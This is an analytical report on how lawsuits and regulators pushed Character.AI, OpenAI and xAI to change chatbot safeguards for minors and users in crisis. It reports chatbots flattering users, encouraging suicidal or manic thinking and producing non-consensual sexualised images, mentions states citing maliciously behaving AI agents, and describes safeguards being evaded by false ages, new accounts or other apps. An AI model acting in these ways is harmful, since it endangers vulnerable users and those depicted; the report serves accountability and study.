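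On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced early safety measures meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline when the software detected certain keywords, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The filing came too late to have caused these changes, but managers may have known a suit was coming.

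The pop-up offered little protection at first. Soon after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré's team found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a real hotline.

After the Texas suit, the company announced its separate model for under-18s and promised parental controls for early 2025, The Jordan Times reported. The controls arrived in March as a weekly email showing parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The teenager had to sign the parents up, and they couldn't see the conversations. None of these measures ended the long, intimate conversations that the families blamed.

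### Speech or product

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. She let Garcia's product liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations.

The distinction matters because American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective design but seldom award damages for speech. If Conway had accepted the company's argument, families would have had little chance of collecting anything. Her ruling raised the damages the company could expect to pay and moved the case towards discovery and a trial planned for November 2026. But it was only a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties later settled.

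### Why the company closed the chats

The ban came five months after the ruling, and by then the company was under pressure from several directions.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Would it have ended minors' chats? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Judge Conway lets Garcia's product claims proceed | No, but a jury could later award damages |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | No, but they threaten to use all their powers |
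| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children | No, it asks only for information |
| 13 October | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | No, it requires crisis procedures and, for minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| 28 October | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Yes, if Congress passes it |
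| 29 October | Character.AI announces the ban | Yes, for users it identifies as minors |

The Senate bill is the only measure in the table that would have required the ban, but senators introduced it one day before the announcement. The company had already planned a new system for checking ages, so the bill probably affected the timing of the announcement at most. California's law, due to take effect in January 2026, let families sue over violations but allowed minors to keep chatting. On the day he signed it, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Character.AI therefore went further than the law required, two weeks after the veto removed the strongest legal threat in its home state.

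According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), the company attributed the ban partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also called the ban the right thing to do while the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers remained unknown. He mentioned OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable.

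Anand had taken the job only in June, and had since defended his own young child's use of the app. He told Wired that users would not mistake a character for a real companion, in an interview that Futurism later compared with the ban. The long-term effects were no better understood in October than they had been that summer, so concern about them doesn't explain the timing of the ban. The regulators' questions explain it better. The company didn't mention the lawsuits, but that is little evidence of whether they influenced the decision, since it was still a defendant in them.

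A comparison with other companies suggests that the suits mattered too. The attorneys general also addressed their August letter to OpenAI and Meta (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025), and both companies received the Federal Trade Commission's orders. That autumn, OpenAI introduced parental controls and Meta announced that parents would be able to block chats with its AI characters, but neither closed its chatbot to teenagers. Character.AI faced much the same pressure from regulators but far more family suits over chatbots, and it had less money to pay a large verdict. The comparison covers only three companies, and their products differ. A teenager can use ChatGPT for homework, while Character.AI mainly sold the conversations that the families objected to.

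The litigation partly prompted the regulators' interest. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by the states, reports that several states began investigating after Garcia sued. Without her lawsuit, some of the inquiries that the company cited might never have begun.

The ban also made business sense. By the summer of 2025 the company was looking for a buyer or a few hundred million dollars of new investment, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Fewer legal risks would have made it easier to sell. About 2.1 million of its 21.6 million American accounts, or 10%, had a declared age under 18. Still, the ban hurt the business more than adding a hotline button. Anand acknowledged to The Verge that users spent far less time on the features that teenagers could keep, such as making videos.

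Outside pressure very likely caused the ban, and it is fairly likely that the ban would not have happened without the families' lawsuits. No family had yet collected anything, so the suits probably worked by drawing in regulators and threatening a large verdict. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, about ten weeks after the ban was announced, and kept the terms confidential. Managers may have hoped that the ban would make a settlement easier. Fortune (2026) noted that the ban might also protect the company from further suits.

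### What happened after the ban

The company planned to use software to identify minors from their conversations, their activity on the site and their connected social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Adults wrongly flagged as minors could show identification to an outside company. Garcia said the plan was meaningless unless the company was open about how it would work, Bloomberg Government reported.

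The ban took effect for users the company identified as minors, but it was easy to get around. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. AirDroid's *Is Character AI Safe for Kids?* describes a test in which the site let testers who entered an adult's birthday use and create characters without proof of age. It asked for a face scan only when they tried to unlock adult content.

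AirDroid sells parental-control software, so it has a reason to find fault. Its testers also used a new account, which gave software that judges age from conversations little to analyze. In a fairer test, testers would use an account registered to an adult, write like a 13-year-old for several weeks, and see whether the site intervened. Without such tests or the company's own error rates, nobody outside the company can say what share of minors the ban kept out.

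The ban also left much of the product unchanged. Teenagers could still use Stories, a feature for setting up scenes between characters, and Kentucky alleged that some of these scenes depicted violence and explicit relationships. Adults could still talk to characters that posed as professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over one that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that two consumer groups, US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a "therapist" character that promised to keep everything they told it private. The company held the text of users' conversations and was by then trying to sell it.

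Meetali Jain, who represented several of the families, called the ban a good first step but said it did nothing about the features that made people of all ages emotionally dependent on the characters. She also said that cutting off dependent teenagers suddenly might harm them. No published figures show whether fewer young people came to harm after November 2025.

### Whether the lawsuits bankrupted the company

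Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Anand's successor, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

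Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on Koebler's reporting, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, while its highest monthly revenue ever was $5.3 million. Even if every month had matched that record, Character.AI would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs.

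Legal trouble could still have determined when the company failed. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month by August 2026, so a $200 million investment would have covered about two years of losses. The suits may have kept investors away, but the company's finances alone would have deterred many. The ban probably also reduced advertising revenue, though the company had only begun showing ads in mid-2025. Litigation was most likely a contributing cause of the bankruptcy, not the main one.

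This is an awkward success for campaigners. The states were still negotiating safety terms with the company, much as they did with Meta, when it filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy also pauses most private suits. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer laws, as Kentucky may want to do, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process. The company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and the bids for its assets total about $52 million. Families who haven't settled may get very little from the company, although Google can still pay those who have a claim against it. Kentucky also sued the two founders personally, which gives other founders some reason to worry about lawsuits even if their companies fail.

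### Whether the ban will survive the sale

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer should use age checks that don't rely on a declared birthdate, limit minors' open-ended chats, provide safeguards for users in crisis, and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale. They pointed out that the existing ban was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it at any time.

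The states made little progress at first. A draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The leading bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up one day before Character.AI chose it. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. They objected that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with users' chats or require it to honour requests to delete them (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

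The sale the states opposed covered more than 2.1 million minors' accounts. When Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.AI promised that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to the buyer, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). The states' objections are the most likely reason, though the buyer may also have wanted to avoid data that would attract lawsuits. The exclusion presumably doesn't cover children who gave a false age, and the states think there are many.

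Character.AI also said that the buyer was committed to keeping its safety standards, but the announcement did not mention any binding duty to keep minors out of open-ended chat. A buyer in a sale like this normally takes the assets free of most old claims. If the buyer reopened the chats to minors, it could face new suits and would have to follow California's law. But a newly formed company may own little besides the platform, so its owners might lose only what they invested. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the judge could still write safety terms into the order approving it.

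## The ChatGPT suicide lawsuits and OpenAI's safeguards

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI faced much of the same pressure as Character.AI, but it kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and added safeguards. The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family and helped him plan his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death*. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that nobody had stepped in.

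### Five weeks of announcements

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In it, the company admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the model might point a user to a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. The company promised to fix this and to introduce parental controls "soon".

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said the controls would arrive within a month. On 16 September it announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it was working on software to estimate whether a user was under 18. When the software was unsure, ChatGPT would treat the user as a minor until they proved otherwise. Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots the same day.

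OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). To link their accounts, a parent sends an invitation and the teenager has to accept it. A filter then reduces graphic content, sexual or violent role-play and extreme beauty ideals on the teenager's account, and only the parent can turn it off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT won't work and switch off voice, memory or image generation. When the software detects signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The teenager can unlink the account at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

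OpenAI therefore met its one-month deadline. Age prediction took longer and reached users in January 2026.

### What the suit changed

The suit could have affected whether these safeguards came at all, how soon they came, or what they contained.

Some of the work was under way before the Raines sued. On 4 August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It admitted that GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. The suit can't have caused any of this, although earlier press reports about distressed users might have.

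It is harder to tell when OpenAI began work on parental controls. To Vima reported that OpenAI had said it was working on them before it gave a date on 2 September, but the earliest statement seems to be from 26 August, the day the Raines sued. OpenAI's 4 August post listed several planned changes and didn't mention parents. In September, OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year". That may well be true, since the Raines' lawyers could expose a false claim in discovery, but OpenAI was by then a defendant and had a reason to say the work began before the suit.

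OpenAI would probably have added parental controls eventually. Character.AI already had some, and Meta, which the Raines had not sued, announced its own in October.

There is better evidence that the suit affected the timing. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had made it important to speak sooner. This explains only the timing of the announcement. The suit could have sped up the product too, because 34 days is enough time for a large company to build account linking and a page of settings. OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing told reporters at the launch that the company had "felt urgency around this for a while", but it had not given a public date before the suit.

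The plans also changed after the suit. On 26 August OpenAI said only that parents would get more insight into how their teenagers used ChatGPT and more say over it. A week later it promised to alert parents when a teenager was in acute distress, which the Raines had asked the court to order. OpenAI first mentioned the blackout hours on 16 September, calling them "a new control we're adding". It also partly reversed its position on calling the police. On 26 August it had defended not reporting users at risk of suicide, citing privacy. Three weeks later it said it might call the police about a teenager in acute distress if it couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI probably hadn't settled the design before the suit, since it was still adding features two weeks before launch.

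The table compares the main changes the Raines asked the court to order with what OpenAI did voluntarily.

| What the Raines wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Age verification for all users | Estimates age with software, and asks for proof only from adults it takes for minors |
| Parental consent and controls for minors | Offers controls if both the parent and the teenager agree to link accounts |
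| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts parents with linked accounts, after staff find signs of acute distress |
| An automatic end to conversations about suicide methods | Trains ChatGPT to withhold the information and refer the user to a crisis line |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Nothing comparable |

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed the parental controls as an attempt to deflect accountability, according to Samaa TV's *After teen suicide OpenAI rushes out major update to ChatGPT*. His criticism seems too harsh for the alerts, which address a central complaint in the suit. It is fairer to the package as a whole, because OpenAI decides how strict each measure is and no outsider can enforce any of them.

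Regulators were pressing OpenAI in the same weeks. The 44 attorneys general sent their warning letter the day before the suit. It focused on sexual conversations, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), so it doesn't explain the suicide alerts very well. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. They wrote to the company in early September about deaths linked to its chatbot, including a young Californian's suicide. OpenAI credits both offices with helping to inform the controls.

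The Raine case therefore very likely led OpenAI to release the controls sooner, and likely led it to include the parent alerts. It is less certain how much of this came from fear of the lawsuit itself. The case also gave senators a witness and the two attorneys general a reason to write to OpenAI, and the company may have worried more about these officials than about a jury.

The timing of OpenAI's later safety measures is much weaker evidence, because the company made an announcement about teenagers or distressed users roughly every two weeks between 26 August and the end of October 2025.

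### How well the safeguards work

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations in a given week that explicitly suggested they were planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025), so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

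OpenAI said that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025). *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that, on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the 15 August version. On suicide and self-harm, the rate rose less, from 77% to 91%.

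These figures are better evidence of change than a list of new features because they describe how the model behaved. OpenAI was also making progress before the suit. It said on 26 August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The later improvement looks larger, which would fit with OpenAI putting more effort into the problem after the suit, but the company may not have measured both improvements in the same way.

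OpenAI also chose the test conversations, decided what counted as a good response and graded the results. It picked hard cases on purpose, so a 9% failure rate on the suicide test doesn't mean 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. But even if the real rate were 1%, ChatGPT would be failing about 12,000 people a week. The figures also don't show whether fewer users harmed themselves.

Outside testers have been less impressed. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and its head of AI programs, Robbie Torney, called them a good starting point in OpenAI's launch announcement. But when the group then tested ChatGPT with the controls on, it rated the product "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support, according to Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington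 Post* columnist, got around the controls in minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

A bigger weakness is that the controls do nothing for families that don't use them. Suppose one family in ten links accounts, and the alerts catch 80% of crises among those teenagers. Parents would then hear about 8% of all crises. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI, in *An update on our mental health-related work*, has described the uptake only as "encouraging". Torney and Radesky note that parental controls on social media have failed to help most families because parents don't understand or don't adopt them.

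This makes age prediction more important, because it can protect a teenager whose parents have never opened the settings. In August 2026 OpenAI built on it with ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when the software estimates that a user is under 18. The mode adds alerts about disordered eating and limits how much ChatGPT can act like a human. Torney and Radesky welcomed the approach but wanted to know how often OpenAI misses teenagers who log out or give a false age, how often its alerts fail, and how long they take to reach a parent.

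In a suit filed in November 2026, Oregon's attorney general alleged that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI designed its self-harm alerts for acute distress, so a question about suicide might not be enough to trigger one. OpenAI and the state could therefore both be describing the system correctly, though many parents would expect to hear about such a question.

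In August 2025, OpenAI said it was also considering letting users name a person for ChatGPT to contact in a severe crisis. It later introduced this feature as Trusted Contact, which it describes as an extension of the parent alerts to anyone over 18. Like the parental controls, it has the weakness that people must choose to use it.

### How users brought back GPT-4o

The public also pressed OpenAI to restore a model that was worse for vulnerable people. On 7 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Raine suit, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they preferred the old model's writing and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week.

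This was among the quickest concessions any AI company has made to its users, and it probably made ChatGPT less safe for some of them. If GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, then GPT-4o gave at least a third more. The Raines blamed GPT-4o for their son's death, and later plaintiffs named it too. One of them, a disabled man with bipolar disorder, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

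Customer complaints almost certainly caused the reversal. OpenAI had just withdrawn the model, so it evidently hadn't planned to keep it, and no law or competitor required it to change course. Bringing it back was also easy because the model already existed, and the people complaining were paying customers who could cancel that day. A family asking for stricter safeguards has much less commercial leverage, because the safeguards may annoy other customers.

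Some adult users objected when OpenAI launched the parental controls and began passing sensitive conversations to more cautious models. Belanger (2025) reported in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* that they demanded the company treat them like adults. In October Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution over mental health and would relax the limits for adults.

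User complaints had earlier made the product safer. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that users mocked it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users seem to get quick results when they object to changes that spoil the product for them, whether or not they are asking for more safety.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another round of protests. It said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The first protest had kept it available for six months.

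### When OpenAI calls the police

In its statement of 26 August 2025, OpenAI also said that its software looked for users who seemed to be planning violence against other people and passed their conversations to a small team. The team could ban these users, and OpenAI might tell the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

That threshold came under scrutiny after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed this about ten days after the shooting, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives. Within a week, OpenAI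 told the government that its criteria were now more flexible and it would have reported the account under the new rules.

The shooting and the publicity very probably explain why OpenAI made this commitment to the government when it did. It is less clear how much of the rule had already changed, because the company was revising its safeguards throughout that winter.

A looser rule also has drawbacks. Real attackers are so rare that even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and the software flags 90 of them along with one in every 100,000 other users. Human reviewers would then have to find the 90 real cases among about 9,000 false ones. If they report too many users to the police, officers will waste time on innocent people, and some users may stop confiding in a chatbot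 that could have steered them to help.

OpenAI still argues in court that it is not responsible for such attacks. A woman has sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss her case, saying it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that makes this argument has some reason to keep its referral rules vague, because plaintiffs can use a clear promise to report threats as evidence that it accepted a duty.

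### The families' cases in San Francisco

Dozens of private plaintiffs have now sued OpenAI. Meetali Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California's state courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

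The courts have grouped many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, so the families don't have to argue the same points separately, and one early ruling could affect all the cases. The judge may have to decide whether to treat ChatGPT as a product or its answers as protected speech, a question that Judge Conway answered only provisionally for Character.AI.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In November 2025 it told the court that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died, so that ChatGPT would keep talking where it had once refused. If discovery confirms this, it will strengthen the case that outside pressure was needed, because it would show that OpenAI loosened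 its rules when it wasn't under that pressure.

### What the states want

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that a group of states opened a joint investigation into the company later that month, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Oregon sued on 17 November.

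| Plaintiff | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Florida | An end to misleading safety claims; parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13; penalties and damages |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Changes to how ChatGPT works; stronger protection for users; penalties and damages; in some suits, limits on self-improving AI |
| Oregon | Stronger safeguards; at least $2.035 billion |

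All ten states rely mainly on consumer protection law, as the states did against Meta. They argue that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe when the company knew otherwise. This argument does not require them to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which may be the hardest part of the families' cases. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit.

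Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court counted one such violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida is also suing Altman personally, alleging among other things that he pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review.

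These sums are small for OpenAI, which is worth more than $850 billion according to the same complaint. Oregon's demand is about 0.24% of that. The state filed it in Multnomah County Circuit Court, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Court orders that changed the product would probably matter more, especially if ten states each won a different one.

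OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The lawsuits are mostly about the few who use it for hours, and an average gives little information about them.

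The states suing OpenAI have less political support than those that sued Meta. The 2023 cases against Meta involved 42 attorneys general from both parties, while seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is a Democrat, so the coalition may be widening.

Some of the October suits go beyond children's safety. Several states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, Xinhua reported. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that behaved maliciously, and that Iowa has brought a separate claim over how the company tests such agents. A judge may doubt that a consumer protection law covers these claims. But a state can argue that OpenAI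 misled the public about the risk of a future catastrophe without having to find a victim of one.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases, so OpenAI has made all its changes to ChatGPT so far by choice and could reverse them. The states' joint case against Meta took two years and ten months to produce a binding order. At that pace, Florida's case would produce one in the spring of 2029.

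## Grok's sexualised images and the threat of national bans

The states' cases against OpenAI may take years, but a government can hurt a company within days by blocking its product. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. The British government threatened to ban X, the social network owned by xAI, where Grok was posting the images. X restricted the feature twice in about a week. Reporters and researchers tested both restrictions, so outsiders can compare X's announcements with what Grok did afterwards.

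### How users made the images, and how many

In late 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention Grok's account and write "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Such requests had begun to surface in May. They multiplied after xAI opened its image tools to all users in December and Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on New Year's Eve. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

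The *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted roughly 6,700 an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate nine days would produce 1.4 million, so the three estimates are in the same range.

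The Center's figure is highest partly because it covers men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the three methods could show whether the person in the picture had agreed, though most probably had not. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that nearly all were replies, 97.5% of them written by someone other than the original poster. That figure includes ordinary questions to Grok as well as requests for images.

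The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and scaled this up to the 4.6 million images it thought Grok had made:

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a tenth of that number would be appalling, but the claim is too strong. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate that could be off by about 20% in either direction through chance alone, and judging someone's age from a picture adds more error. Some of the images may also not meet the legal definition.

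### Which pressure moved the company

The table lists the company's steps alongside surrounding events. Most of the dates come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by AI Forensics, the Paris non-profit where Bouchaud works.

| Date | Pressure | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | |
| 3 January | | Musk warns that users who make illegal content will face consequences |
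| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 8–9 January | Britain's prime minister raises the possibility of a ban | X lets only paying users request images from Grok's account |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
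| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 15–16 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI; the Philippines blocks Grok; California orders xAI to stop | |

No country had blocked Grok when X introduced the paywall, so the blocks can't have caused it. Ofcom's deadline is a more likely cause. RTTNews reported that X answered by 9 January, and X would have wanted to show Ofcom that it had acted. The company doesn't seem to have been planning a limit for long, since Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator. But the paywall also suited X commercially. Verified users requested 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, and AI Forensics complained that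 X had made money from the restriction without removing the capability.

The second restriction was a bigger commercial sacrifice for X because it applied to paying customers too. California's investigation began the same day, but it probably did not prompt X to change its filters. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so X had apparently made the change before California acted or within hours of it. The investigation may still have affected when X announced the restriction. St. Clair sued the day after the announcement, so her lawsuit could not have caused either restriction, though she had already said publicly that she was considering suing.

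The remaining explanations are bad publicity, the two Asian blocks, and pressure from British and European regulators. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X stopped users worldwide from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only in countries where they were illegal. This suggests that publicity was not X's only concern, because a company worried only about embarrassment would have had little reason to vary its rules by country.

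X also restricted Grok's public account while leaving the separate Grok app and website largely alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, covers X but not the app. Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI was also outside its remit (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). This pattern is consistent with a company doing what regulators could compel, but bad publicity could explain it nearly as well, since images made privately in an app attract fewer complaints.

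The clearest effect of a block came after the second restriction. The Philippines restored access within a week, after xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks. By April, SpaceX, which had since absorbed xAI, was warning investors that inquiries into the images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Lawyers list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning shows that the company had noticed the blocks but is weak evidence of its motives in January.

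Outside pressure almost certainly caused the restrictions. Rival chatbots already refused such requests, so xAI could have added the safeguard in May 2025, but it waited until governments were involved. Official threats very likely mattered more than private suits. I am much less sure which threat mattered most, because they all arrived within about a week. My guess is Britain's, if only because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have the site blocked. But officials relied on reporters and researchers for evidence, and Ofcom says it opened its investigation after widespread reports about Grok.

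### What the tests found

On Grok's public account the restrictions worked fairly well. Suppose that paying users went on requesting as many images as before. The paywall would then have cut the total to 22% of its earlier level, and the filters cut the share showing people in minimal clothing from 53% to at most 10%. Together these would leave

$$0.22 \times \frac{0.10}{0.53} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4% of the earlier number. This is only a rough figure, because some users may have subscribed in order to continue. Conger and colleagues also found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

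The restrictions did little elsewhere. After the paywall was introduced, The Verge tested Grok's website, its app and the Grok tab inside X with free accounts, and all three could still be used to undress people in images. On 26 January, twelve days after the second announcement, a reporter got Grok to put a consenting colleague in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and as a verified user of X. The method worked from Britain and through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026).

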